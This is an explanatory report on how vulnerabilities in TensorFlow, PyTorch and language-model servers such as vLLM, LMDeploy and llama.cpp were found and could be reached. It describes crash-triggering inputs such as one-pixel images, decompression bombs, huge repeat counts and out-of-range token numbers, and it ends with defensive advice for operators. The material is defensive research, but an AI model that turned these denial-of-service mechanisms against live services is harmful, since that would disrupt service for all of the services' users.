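Of the 39 CVE numbers assigned to bugs that IvySyn found, 22 were for aborts, 17 were for invalid memory accesses, and none were for floating-point exceptions. The aborts were all in TensorFlow, so IvySyn may account for part of the increase in CHECK advisories in 2022. None of TensorScope's eight CVE numbers were for floating-point exceptions either, although the tool found 14 in Paddle and Huawei's framework MindSpore. Other people or tools must therefore have found most of the divisions by zero in TensorFlow's CVE record.

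### Who could make the same call?

Christou and colleagues call each of their Python programs a "Proof of Vulnerability". Each program demonstrates that a certain call crashes the framework, but the person who writes that call into a program can already stop the process in other ways.

The program for EditDistance, for instance, passes six tensors directly to the operation, and one of them contains a huge negative position. In an app that uses EditDistance to suggest spelling corrections, the user would type only a word, and the app would work out the positions of the letters, normally counting up from zero. The user could not enter a negative position, and so could not cause the crash unless the app had a flaw of its own.

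A crash that occurs in C++ may not occur when the function is called from Python, because TensorFlow runs some checks only in Python. Qin and colleagues found that some of their apparent bugs disappeared when they called the function from Python. They reported only the bugs they could reproduce there, which took 10 to 30 minutes of work per bug.

Deng, Meng and colleagues point out that an attacker would usually have to build a special model to reach a flawed operation, and that it is hard to tell whether a given model reaches it. They tested whether some of the bugs they found could harm real models, but these bugs caused wrong results rather than crashes. An error in a converter reduced the accuracy of MobileNet, an image classifier, from 72.3% to 68.8%. Christou and colleagues left exploitation out of their study, as researchers who test other software libraries often do.

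To test what someone can do just by sending input, a researcher would have to keep a finished application and its model fixed and change only the photo, sound or text. Xiao and colleagues came close to this when they used a crafted file to make a sound classifier hang. AIModel-Mutator changes the model, and the other fuzzers choose the arguments of individual functions, so their crash counts don't measure how many services a stranger could stop.

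A function may still be flawed even if these tools find no fault in it. IvySyn never tested 127 of the TensorFlow kernels it had prepared, because none of the developers' tests reached them. FlashFuzz had no working harness for 54% of TensorFlow's operations. It also kept each dimension below 16 by default, so it would miss a crash that requires a very large shape.

### Reading the code instead of running it

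Static analysers look for mistakes in source code without running it. In *Automatic Static Vulnerability Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues tested five analysers on 410 flaws that developers had already fixed, including 245 in TensorFlow. They ran the tools on the code from before each fix and checked by hand whether any warning described the flaw.

The tools found five of the 410 flaws, or 1.2%. The paper prints the percentage as 0.01% and elsewhere gives the number of flaws found as four. Three of the tools, Cppcheck, Infer and the Clang static analyzer, found none. All five tools missed the ten divisions by zero among the 410 flaws.

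Even the successes were partly luck. In one case, a thread's stack was too small, and TensorFlow's developers enlarged it. Flawfinder had marked the right line, but only because the line contained a function called `StrCat`, whose name resembles that of a risky C function for joining text.

Flawfinder and a similar tool, RATS, search the code for the names of functions known to be risky. A division by zero in a kernel uses the ordinary division operator rather than one of these functions. To recognise the danger, a tool would have to trace a dimension from the Python call to the divisor and determine which values `OP_REQUIRES` has already ruled out. It could instead warn about every division whose divisor might be zero, but developers would then have to sort through many false alarms. A fuzzer avoids this difficulty because the processor signals an error when the division by zero occurs.

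The trial can't fairly compare static analysis with fuzzing, since nobody ran the fuzzers on the same 410 flaws. It also covered only general-purpose tools, two of which are no longer in active development. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such tools detected 20% to 53% of the flaws in ordinary software. Rules written for TensorFlow's own macros might narrow the gap. *Rise From The Ashes* (2026) instead applies language models to the static analysis of frameworks.

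AI agents can both read code and run it. According to *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), an agent guesses at a flaw, searches the source files, traces data through them and runs tests, then revises its guess. The paper reports that the coding agent Claude Code, running the model GLM-5.3, succeeded on 84.5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. This figure is not directly comparable with the 1.2% for static analysers, because reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering a new one.

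Such searches are also becoming a service. *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research, lists an opt-in service for open-source software that Anthropic launched in October 2026. TensorFlow and PyTorch are both open source. Agents typically report the path that leads to a flaw. If an agent started from a real application, it could look for a path from a user's upload to an unchecked division in a kernel, instead of only writing another call that crashes.

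## Evidence from the credits: were the flaws found by accident?

People easily create empty tensors by mistake. A program that searches a photo collection and finds no matches may pass a batch of zero images to a model, where an unchecked division crashes the program. It is therefore plausible that people found most of these flaws by accident, although published arguments for this are hard to find.

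Someone could have "stumbled on" a flaw in two ways. A user might hit a crash in ordinary work, such as training a model. Or a tester might be looking for wrong results, for instance by comparing a CPU's answers with a GPU's, and have a test program crash. In a deliberate search, by contrast, somebody tries awkward inputs or reads the code to find crashes.

The CVE Project's record format has optional credits for the finder of a flaw and for any tools used to find it. It also has a discovery field, for which lmodel's page *source_discovery* gives INTERNAL, EXTERNAL and USER as example values. But GitHub entered "UNKNOWN" in the CVE Program's record of the `tf.tile` crash, as it did for FractionalAvgPool. The best remaining evidence is the "Reported by" column in TensorFlow's advisory index.

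### Sorting 433 credits

The table counts each advisory once, by the finder's employer or university. If a person's affiliation appears on one line but not on another, the count uses it for both. The one advisory that names both a company and a university is in the company column.

| Year | Security companies and company security teams | Universities | Found internally | Reported on GitHub | Other or unclear |
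|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2020 | 28 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 177 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 2022 | 23 | 84 | 39 | 9 | 15 |
| 2023 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 251 | 86 | 54 | 21 | 21 |

Two Chinese companies dominate the first column. The security company Qihoo 360 has sole credit for 151 advisories and Baidu for 88. Among the universities, Brown leads with 41. The last column includes six advisories credited to "multiple authors", one with no credit, and those credited to several people who gave no affiliation.

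These totals limit how common accidents can have been. If every flaw outside the first two columns was found by accident, accidents would account for 96 of the 433 flaws, or 22%. If university researchers also found all of theirs by accident, the total would rise to 182, or 42%. Accidents would be the majority only if the companies' security teams had also found at least 35 of their flaws that way.

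The credits also help explain why CHECK failures became so common in the 2022 advisories while divisions by zero declined. Of the 58 advisories from that year with CHECK in the title, 37 credit university researchers and none credits a company's security team. Companies had reported nearly all the divisions by zero the year before. Much of the shift therefore came from a change in who was looking for flaws.

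### Who found the divisions by zero

Qihoo 360 has sole credit for 35 of the 58 divisions by zero, Baidu has sole credit for 19, and the two share one. The other three are credited to individuals. A researcher at the University of Virginia reported the flaw in FractionalMaxPool, and one at Singapore Management University reported a flaw in an operation that proposes boxes around objects. Jingyi Shi, whose credit gives no affiliation, reported the Conv2D crash that happens only on an empty image with padding.

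None of the 58 came from a public GitHub report or from TensorFlow's own staff. The `max_pool3d` crash came from GitHub, but a count by title probably misses it. Including it would make one in 59 from GitHub.

The order of the advisories also suggests that the flaws were found by a deliberate search. Advisories TFSA-2021-081 to TFSA-2021-090 describe ten divisions by zero, all in TensorFlow Lite and all credited to Qihoo 360. They cover operations as different as looking up a word's numerical representation and rearranging the pixels of an image. A developer whose app crashed would normally report only the operation that caused the crash.

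### Matching names to known searches

Most credits give a name but no method. Eleven mention "variant analysis", which means deliberately looking elsewhere for flaws similar to a known one. Ten of these are from 2020 and also name Qihoo 360, although they don't make clear whether the company or TensorFlow's developers did the analysis.

The finders of many other flaws later described their tools. The fuzzer *ConFL* comes from Qihoo 360's AI security laboratory, and two of its authors, Tian Yu and Xuan Wang, appear in the advisory credits with their names in the opposite order. ConFL found 84 TensorFlow flaws that received CVE numbers, and floating-point exceptions were among the five most common types. These discoveries are hard to call accidental, because ConFL chooses test values from a special set that includes zero, and in one experiment it generated 10,000 inputs for each of 1,266 operations,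 more than 12 million in total.

However, Qihoo 360 did not find everything with ConFL. The company has full or shared credit for 154 advisories, so even if those include all 84 of ConFL's flaws, the other 70 were found another way. ConFL also calls operations through the Python interface of the full version of TensorFlow, whereas 20 of the company's 35 divisions by zero were in TensorFlow Lite. The company's researchers may have found those 20 by reading the code or with a different tool.

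The evidence for Baidu has a similar gap. Yakun Zhang and Ying Wang, who share many of its credits, worked on AIModel-Mutator, which favours empty tensors. But Feng and colleagues tested it on TensorFlow 2.4.3, which came out after version 2.5.0. Baidu had already reported 17 of its 19 divisions by zero in time for 2.5.0, so that experiment did not uncover them. It does show that the same people were looking for crashes later that year, and given the number of their earlier reports, they were probably already doing so in the spring. An engineer's program may have crashed by chance and given the team the idea, but one accidental crash would not account for 84 advisories in a year.

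The link is closer for the universities. Brown has 41 advisories, about as many as the 39 CVE numbers assigned to IvySyn's findings there. Singapore Management University, with 17 advisories, produced *SkipFuzz*, which detects crashes but not wrong results. The Beijing Institute of Technology has ten credits, all for CHECK failures and all naming the same person. Its fuzzer *Ache-Fuzz* found 38 new TensorFlow vulnerabilities, 15 of which received CVE numbers. Those 15 may include some of the ten credited to the institute.

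The 54 internal discoveries are harder to classify. Thirty of them have consecutive numbers, TFSA-2022-030 to TFSA-2022-059, and many concern the code that loads or optimises a model's graph. They probably came from a concentrated effort, and Google was already fuzzing TensorFlow at the time. An older internal discovery was a crash when converting a Python string to a 16-bit number, which a programmer could do by mistake during ordinary work.

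### The public reports on GitHub

The 21 advisories marked "Reported on GitHub" seem the most likely to come from ordinary users, although researchers using fuzzers can also open issues there.

One of these advisories covers operations that combine the rows of a tensor by group, such as `segment_sum`. The caller gives each row a group number, normally 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the output has one row for every number up to the largest. The program that OSV reproduces supplies a single row and assigns it to group 1,676,240,524,292,489,355. Each output row contains ten numbers, so the output would have about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ elements, more than a signed 64-bit integer can represent, and a CHECK fails. The group number alone doesn't show whether the flaw was found by accident, because a fuzzer could easily have chosen it, but a user might also have supplied a 64-bit customer number by mistake.

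The `tf.tile` program in OSV's entry, by contrast, suggests that someone deliberately tried an enormous value. It uses the round number 100,000,000 three times as a repeat count, and it is hard to think of an ordinary task that would need that many repeats.

Better evidence comes from *SkipFuzz*, which compared the bug reports linked from TensorFlow's advisories with those from earlier academic fuzzers to check which crashes were new. It attributed seven new vulnerabilities to FreeFuzz and one each to DocTer and DeepREL. TensorFlow's index links very few advisories to a public issue unless the report came from GitHub, so most of these nine probably belong to the 21. That would leave perhaps a dozen or so for everyone else, including ordinary users.

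Some titles do suggest ordinary use. One crash occurred when loading quantized TensorFlow Lite models, which store numbers in fewer bits to make the model smaller, and another when converting such a model. A third occurred when `tf.histogram_fixed_width`, which counts how many values fall into each of several ranges, was given a NaN. Training that goes wrong often produces NaNs, and a developer might well draw a histogram to find out why.

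These few reports are valuable because, unlike a fuzzer's, they show that a real program can reach the flaw. If a model can produce a NaN from an unusual input, someone who sends that input might cause the same crash without knowing anything about the framework.

### Crashes found while testing for wrong answers

Some of the academic tools were designed mainly to find incorrect results. DeepREL, described in *Fuzzing Deep-Learning Libraries via Automated Relational API Inference* (2022), finds functions that ought to behave in related ways and checks whether they do. It found 162 bugs in PyTorch and TensorFlow, and developers confirmed 106 of them as previously unknown.

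Crashes were a small part of what such tools reported. According to *SkipFuzz*, the original experiments with FreeFuzz and DeepREL led to 39 bug reports for TensorFlow, of which 10 involved crashes, and 72 for PyTorch, of which 7 did. In total, 17 of the 111 reports, or 15%, involved crashes. Christou and colleagues gave this as a reason for building IvySyn, because earlier tools were not aimed at memory-safety errors.

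These crashes were found only partly by accident. The researchers were not looking for security flaws in particular, but they were deliberately running unusual inputs and were glad to report whatever failed, unlike a user who loses a training run to a crash.

The description fits one group of PyTorch records well. The compiler errors that received CVE numbers in 2025 were found with FUEL, which compares compiled models with uncompiled ones. People who saw only the CVE records might have assumed that a security team had found the errors.

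### Projects that publish no credits

The strongest case for accidental discovery may lie outside TensorFlow, in projects where nobody published a list of finders. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues collected 596 vulnerabilities from five libraries, 346 of them in PyTorch, NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn. They identified most of the flaws from developers' descriptions of code changes, which may not record who noticed the problem. A data analyst could easily run into a memory leak in NumPy or an impossible date in pandas.

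Two later studies had to search PyTorch's public bug tracker because PyTorch had no archive of advisories like TensorFlow's. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (2023) collected 2,459 PyTorch issues and 334 TensorFlow issues as candidates to check by hand. For *Security Knowledge-Guided Fuzzing of Deep Learning Libraries* (2023), researchers read all 407 TensorFlow advisories then available. For PyTorch, they filtered the tracker, where an automatic search produced many false alarms, and ended up with 98 security-related issues.

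Some of those issues came from researchers rather than ordinary users. Qihoo 360's researchers list three out-of-bounds accesses that ConFL found in PyTorch, and four flaws in Baidu's framework Paddle, including a floating-point exception in a pooling operation. All seven have ordinary issue numbers. More recently, the *GPU-Fuzz* researchers opened public issues for all 13 of their bugs, and two of the TensorFlow crashes that Qin and colleagues describe have the ordinary bug numbers 94117 and 94379. The same security team could therefore be named as a finder in TensorFlow's archive and appear as an ordinary user in PyTorch's tracker.

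DeepREL found 13.5% of all the high-priority bugs in PyTorch's tracker over three months. Users, PyTorch's own developers and other tools must have found the remaining 86.5%. Many of those bugs had nothing to do with security, and nobody has published how many each group found, but users and developers could have found many of them by accident.

The large studies of vulnerabilities do not fill this gap. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues recorded even the size of each repair, but not how anyone found the flaw. Lai and colleagues concentrated on patterns among the flaws and the difficulties of fixing them. (The first author of the former study, Nima Shiri Harzevili, seems to have found one himself. An advisory from 2023 about fractional pooling gives an email address with his name.)

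The belief that the flaws were found by accident is wrong for TensorFlow's advisories from 2018 to 2023, especially for the divisions by zero. Deliberate searching probably continued after the archive ended, as later reports on huntr suggest, although people hoping for a reward are not a representative sample of finders. For PyTorch, NumPy, pandas and scikit-learn before 2022, ordinary use may well have exposed most of the flaws, but testing that would mean reading each original bug report and asking the person who wrote it how they found the flaw.

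## Evidence from running services: which flaws an outsider can reach

In 2017, Xiao and colleagues tried to attack finished sample applications just by sending them files, which later fuzzing studies mostly did not do. The crafted sound file that made a TensorFlow sound classifier hang was one of these attacks. Another used a BMP image against a sample classifier built on Caffe, an older framework popular for image recognition. The image made the program open a remote shell, which lets an attacker type commands on the machine from elsewhere.

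A BMP file can include a palette of up to 256 colours, and a number in the file gives the palette's length. OpenCV, the library that Caffe used to read images, reserved 256 × 4 = 1,024 bytes for the palette but copied as many colours as the file specified. If the number was too large, OpenCV wrote past the end of the reserved memory. This happened before the picture became a tensor or any kernel ran, so a check in one of Caffe's own operations would have come too late.

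All 15 CVE numbers in the paper's table belong to libraries that the frameworks depend on, 11 of them to OpenCV. For 12 of the 15, the table lists only denial of service, such as a crash. Torch, the predecessor of PyTorch, is in the table only because the researchers chose a version that reads images with OpenCV, and they describe no attack on a Torch application. They also found an OpenCV bug that might let an image overwrite the classifier's answer in memory. The fix limited an image's width, height and total number of pixels before decoding.

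File decoders are exposed because whoever sends the input controls every byte they read. A classifier wired directly to a camera is safer, but Xiao and colleagues point out that some cameras send their pictures to a cloud server, and an attacker could then imitate the camera.

### A scan with no width

CVE-2023-25661, the crash in Convolution3DTranspose, is a rare TensorFlow flaw that someone might trigger in an ordinary model just by sending data. The one-layer model in GitLab's *CVE-2023-25661* (2023) turns a tensor of shape [1, 32, 32, 32, 3] into one of shape [1, 32, 32, 32, 2], but an input with a width of zero makes a CHECK fail. Nothing in the model's design is unusual, as a stride of zero would be.

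According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-25661*, the attacker needs the "privilege to provide input" to the layer. The severity score of 6.5 is for an attack over a network by someone with an ordinary account. TensorFlow's developers fixed the flaw in versions 2.11.1 and 2.12.0, with changes to TensorFlow and Keras.

The example is still a Python script, not a service. Its successful call uses `predict`, which normally runs the model as a graph. The call that crashes runs the model directly in eager mode, where TensorFlow skips the shape functions. The script therefore doesn't show that a model served as a graph would also crash.

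The service's input format also has to allow a zero dimension. A scan in an image file has at least one column. Nested JSON lists could not express the shape [1, 32, 32, 0, 3], because an empty list cannot record that its missing elements would have had three channels each, but a binary format that states the shape separately could express it. MITRE's record lists no known workarounds, but a service could reject any tensor with a zero dimension before calling the model.

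### One pixel, one crashed server

Language-model servers routinely accept requests from strangers. One of the most widely used is vLLM, an open-source program built on PyTorch. vuln.today's *Vllm* page counts 113 CVE records for it. Part of vLLM receives requests and decodes images and sound, and a separate process called EngineCore runs the model. One EngineCore usually serves many users, so an error that stops it interrupts service for all of them.

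A one-pixel image could crash vLLM's EngineCore when it was running a model of the Idefics3 family. Corgea's *vLLM is vulnerable to DoS in Idefics3 vision models via image payload* reproduces the advisory for this flaw, CVE-2026-22773. A colour image one pixel high and wide has the shape [1, 1, 3], for height, width and channels. The image processor interpreted this as one channel, one row and three columns. It then calculated that the image would produce 17 patches, the pieces into which such models divide a picture, when the tensor held only nine. PyTorch could not split nine patches into 17 and raised an exception. vLLM did not catch it, so EngineCore terminated.

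This flaw closely resembles the FractionalAvgPool crash, which also started with one pixel, but here PyTorch reported a clean error. The fault would therefore have been in the server even under TensorFlow's generous earlier policy. The advisory recommends rejecting very small images and catching the exception. OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026) scores the flaw 6.5, assuming that the attacker has an ordinary account.

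Other vLLM crashes come from numbers that are out of range. A language model looks up each token by its number in a table, and in CVE-2026-116174 a request could contain the token number 9,000,000, far beyond the end of the table. In CVE-2026-116172, a request could ask for 2,147,483,648 alternative tokens, a number that became negative during a conversion. vuln.today attributes both flaws to a newer part of vLLM, written in Rust, that passed the numbers on unchecked. The older Python code already had the necessary checks for the number of alternatives. Similarly, in TensorFlow's convolutions, a check in the kernel did not protect the shape function.

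Users can trigger some crashes by accident. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes one such flaw in a method for speeding up generation. The server crashed whenever a request set a repetition penalty, a common option that discourages a model from repeating itself, so an ordinary customer could have stopped the service for everyone by setting the penalty to 1.1.

### Small requests that fill the memory

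A decompression bomb is a small compressed file that becomes far larger when decoded. For example, a single-colour PNG image of 50,000 × 50,000 pixels compresses to less than 10 MB but takes up 7.5 GB when decoded at three bytes per pixel. Pillow, the Python library that vLLM uses to read images, normally refuses images with too many pixels.

In CVE-2026-116177, vLLM switched this limit off. According to vuln.today, its code for the Nemotron-VL model family set Pillow's maximum to "None" as soon as that code was imported. The setting applies to the whole Python process, so Pillow accepted oversized images for every model and user. Anyone who could reach the server could send one in a chat request, without an account. Servers that never loaded the Nemotron-VL code kept the limit.

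Version 0.25.0 of vLLM, which fixed the flaw, was out by mid-July, when its successor was released (*pypi vllm 0.25.1*). *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) wrongly reported in late October that the developers had patched the flaw that week. People who had upgraded over the summer were already protected without knowing it, but everyone else learned they had a reason to upgrade only from the October record.

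Audio caused more trouble because vLLM limited the size of the compressed file but not the memory that the decoded sound could use. The server rejected sound files larger than 25 MB, but Corgea's *vLLM* entry for CVE-2026-54233 describes a file within that limit containing about 8.7 hours of heavily compressed sound. Decoding it produced about 5.7 GB of numbers. vLLM then copied all the pieces into one continuous array, so memory use peaked at about 14.9 GB for a single request. vLLM also limited clips to 30 seconds, but it applied that limit only after decoding the whole file.

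The developers added a limit on decoded length, 600 seconds by default, to the transcription service. The chat service used the same decoder but had no such limit until version 0.24.0. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-55646*, vLLM also read the entire upload into memory before checking whether it exceeded the 25 MB upload limit.

Users can also exhaust the server's memory through options in the request. The GitLab page describes one that sets how many frames vLLM may take from a video. By adding 74 bytes to a request, the finder raised peak memory from 2,271 to 13,629 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte). Another option, `n`, sets how many alternative answers the user wants. It had no upper limit, so a huge value made vLLM create millions of copies of the request, much as `tf.tile` copies its input when given a huge repeat count. The number of prompts in a single request had no limit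 either, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73559* (2026).

An attacker may not need a file or an option. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-48956* describes how a single oversized web request can fill vLLM's memory. Red Hat rated the flaw "Important" rather than "Moderate" because one request can crash the service and the sender needs no login.

### Addresses that users do not need

Large models often run on several machines, which exchange messages through their own network addresses. An outsider who can reach those addresses may face fewer checks, because the developers expected only other servers to use them.

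LMDeploy, a language-model server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, has such an address for preparing connections between machines. OffSeq's *InternLM LMDeploy 0.9.0 through 0.18.0* (2026) lists a flaw in it as CVE-2026-137657. LMDeploy does not limit the memory it allocates for requests to this address, so a sender can use up the memory without logging in. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-112082* (2026) covers an October denial-of-service record for SGLang, another language-model server.

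The most serious case is in llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, which includes a server that lets one machine use another's processors. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), an outsider could send that server a command to copy data into a tensor with no elements, making it write outside the tensor's memory. This could crash the server or let the attacker run code on the machine. An empty tensor needs no space, which may be why a check on its position let it through, but the record contains no explanation.

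| Flaw | Request | Missing limit or check | Login | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, CVE-2026-116177 | image with a huge number of pixels | maximum number of pixels | none | 0.25.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-116174 | token number outside the vocabulary | range of token numbers | none, if the port is open | 0.24.0 |
| vLLM, CVE-2026-55646 | oversized sound file | upload size, before reading | depends on the server | 0.24.0 |
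| vLLM, CVE-2026-73559 | very long list of prompts | number of prompts | account | 0.26.0 |
| LMDeploy, CVE-2026-137657 | connection message between servers | memory per connection address | none | affects versions up to 0.18.0 |
| llama.cpp, CVE-2026-137567 | copy to an empty tensor | position of the destination | none | b12658 |

None of the six is a division by zero. Ollama, another program for running models locally, had one in version 0.3.14 and earlier (CVE-2025-0317). The zero came from a model file uploaded to the server. The usual argument that the operator should have chosen a trustworthy supplier doesn't help much on a server that lets strangers upload models, because any visitor can supply one.

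### A PyTorch flaw behind a public address

In the image, audio and token cases, the missing check was in the server's own code or settings, but a weakness in PyTorch contributed to CVE-2025-62164. vLLM let users send a prompt as a tensor instead of text. It loaded the tensor with `torch.load`, and PyTorch had stopped checking by default in version 2.8.0 whether the positions stored in a sparse tensor were valid. According to GitLab, a crafted tensor could get past the bounds checks and corrupt memory, which might let the sender run code.

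Fuzzing studies assume roughly this situation when they pass strange tensors directly to a framework. Someone who sends a text prompt has far less control, since the server converts the words into tensors itself. An outsider's control therefore depends on whether the operator chooses to accept tensors, and many chatbot operators have no reason to.

The repair turned PyTorch's check on while vLLM loaded the tensor and then restored the previous setting. But the setting applied to the whole process, and vLLM could load two tensors from one request at the same time. Whichever finished first might switch the check off while the other was still loading. Pillow's pixel limit was also a process-wide setting, and it had caused trouble when one piece of code changed it for all the others.

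### Has anyone attacked these servers?

Attackers look for weaknesses in model servers. On 21 April 2026, GitHub published an advisory for a flaw in LMDeploy that made the server fetch any web address given as the location of an image, including addresses on the operator's internal network. The security company Sysdig set up a honeypot, a decoy server that records attacks. Its *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that the first attempt to exploit the flaw came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory, although nobody had published a working exploit.

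The attacker sent ten requests in eight minutes, using five to look for cloud credentials, databases and other internal services, and four to check whether the server could contact an outside address and to explore its interface. The remaining request went to an LMDeploy endpoint that disconnects servers from each other, which could have interrupted the service. It named no server to disconnect, so the attacker was probably testing whether the endpoint responded. The episode is good evidence that people act on these advisories within hours, but this attacker seems to have been much more interested in getting into the network than in crashing anything.

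The US agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. ThreatRoundup and OffSeq report that the new llama.cpp and LMDeploy flaws are not in it, and vuln.today reports the same for several vLLM crashes. For TensorFlow, Arawa's *CVE-2023-25661* reproduces an assessment of the Convolution3DTranspose crash. The assessment lists the exploitation status as "poc", for proof of concept (a program that demonstrates a flaw), and rates the attack as not easy to automate.

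A flaw may be missing from CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws because the agency has no evidence of an attack, or because it has evidence but has not yet acted on it. The llama.cpp and LMDeploy records came out on 26 November, and OffSeq's data are from the following day, which left almost no time for an attack to come to light. Sysdig noted that LMDeploy was not in the catalogue in April, but it published that report on the day of the attack.

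Crashes are also harder to recognise as attacks than data theft is. A server that runs out of memory after receiving a decompression bomb looks much like one with too many customers, and a monitor may restart it before anyone investigates. An operator who does notice the attack has little reason to tell CISA about a few minutes of downtime. If such attacks happen, many are probably missing from the catalogue.

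Still, some of these flaws have been public for years, and crashing a popular AI service for hours would be hard to hide. EPSS, a system that estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw within 30 days, gives CVE-2026-116177 only 0.3%. vuln.today lists a similar figure for CVE-2026-105759, another flaw that lets an attacker fill vLLM's memory, even though exploit code for it is public. The evidence so far is consistent with outsiders being able to crash many model servers but rarely trying, perhaps because they gain nothing from it.

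### What operators can do

Updating the server removes known flaws, but operators should not wait for a CVE number before doing so, since vLLM released a fix in July for a flaw whose CVE record appeared only in October. Operators can also reduce their exposure to undiscovered flaws. The best measure depends on whether an attack crashes the server, fills its memory or makes it hang.

Checking inputs before they reach the model prevents crashes from bad shapes. An application can reject tensors with a zero dimension and images below a minimum size, or resize every image to one standard shape. It can also remove request options customers don't need, such as the number of video frames. None of this helps if the decoder crashes while reading the file, so the operator should also accept as few file formats as possible.

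Request limits have to apply to whatever uses up memory. A 25 MB limit on uploads stops oversized files but allows a 25 MB file that expands to several gigabytes. A limit on the length of the decoded audio is better. At 48,000 samples a second and four bytes per sample, ten minutes of audio take about 115 MB, so an operator can estimate how many uploads the machine can decode at once. A rate limit, which restricts how often each user may send requests, slows down floods of valid but resource-heavy inputs but doesn't prevent a crash that needs only one request.

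A login reduces the number of possible attackers and lets the operator block a customer who causes trouble, but it has to cover every address on the server. vLLM can require a key, but vuln.today notes that requests to `/tokenize`, which splits text into tokens, bypass the key check. The request with 74 extra bytes used this address. GitLab lists another flaw that let people bypass the key. A separate gateway in front of the server is safer if it checks the login and forwards only requests to the few addresses that customers use. The gateway would also block LMDeploy's connection messages and llama.cpp's copy commands from outside. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-9540* entry, which covers a vaguely described vLLM flaw, also lists restricting network access first in its advice.

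A process under a memory cap can still run out of memory, but Linux then kills something inside the capped group, and the rest of the machine keeps running. Without a cap, Linux may kill an unrelated program instead. If the cap covers the whole model server, the kill still interrupts all of the server's users.

That is why separate processes are useful. If a small worker process decodes each upload under its own memory cap, a decompression bomb kills only that worker, and the server can return an error to the person who sent it. This also contains a division by zero. Python cannot catch the crash within the process, but a parent process can detect that its worker has died. Using a worker takes some extra time and memory, because it has to pass the decoded data back. Running the model in a worker is much less practical, because each copy of a large model may need its own graphics cards. vLLM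 separates EngineCore from the rest of the server, but this does not protect users from one another because they share the same EngineCore.

Automatic restart shortens the outage after a crash, but it is less useful for language models than for ordinary websites because loading a large model can take minutes. If loading takes three minutes, an attacker can keep the server down all day with 480 requests, one after each restart. Few rate limits would stop 20 requests an hour. The operator therefore has to find out which request was running when the process crashed and block whatever made it dangerous. Blocking the exact file is not enough, because the attacker can change one pixel and send a different file.

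Retries can make this worse. Many services resend a failed request to another copy of the server, which helps when the first copy has a hardware fault. But if the request itself causes the crash, retrying it can crash every copy in turn. Services should not retry a request that has already crashed a process.

A restart also depends on the monitor noticing the failure. In CVE-2026-114051, a malformed request stopped the part of vLLM that passes work to the model. Every later request for text then hung, but the server's health check kept passing, so a monitor that relied on it would never have restarted the server. To catch such hangs, operators can have the monitor regularly request a few words from the model and restart the server if none arrive in time.

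Sandboxes matter most when an attacker can do more than crash a program. A sandbox would not have stopped the BMP file from crashing Caffe's sample classifier, but it could have limited the remote shell to an environment with nothing worth stealing. Sysdig recommends that model servers be able to contact only the storage that holds their models and the systems that collect their logs. It also recommends a setting on Amazon's cloud that requires a token before a program can read the machine's credentials. The LMDeploy attacker could make the server fetch an address but could not make it request the token first, so this setting would have protected the credentials even on an unpatched server.
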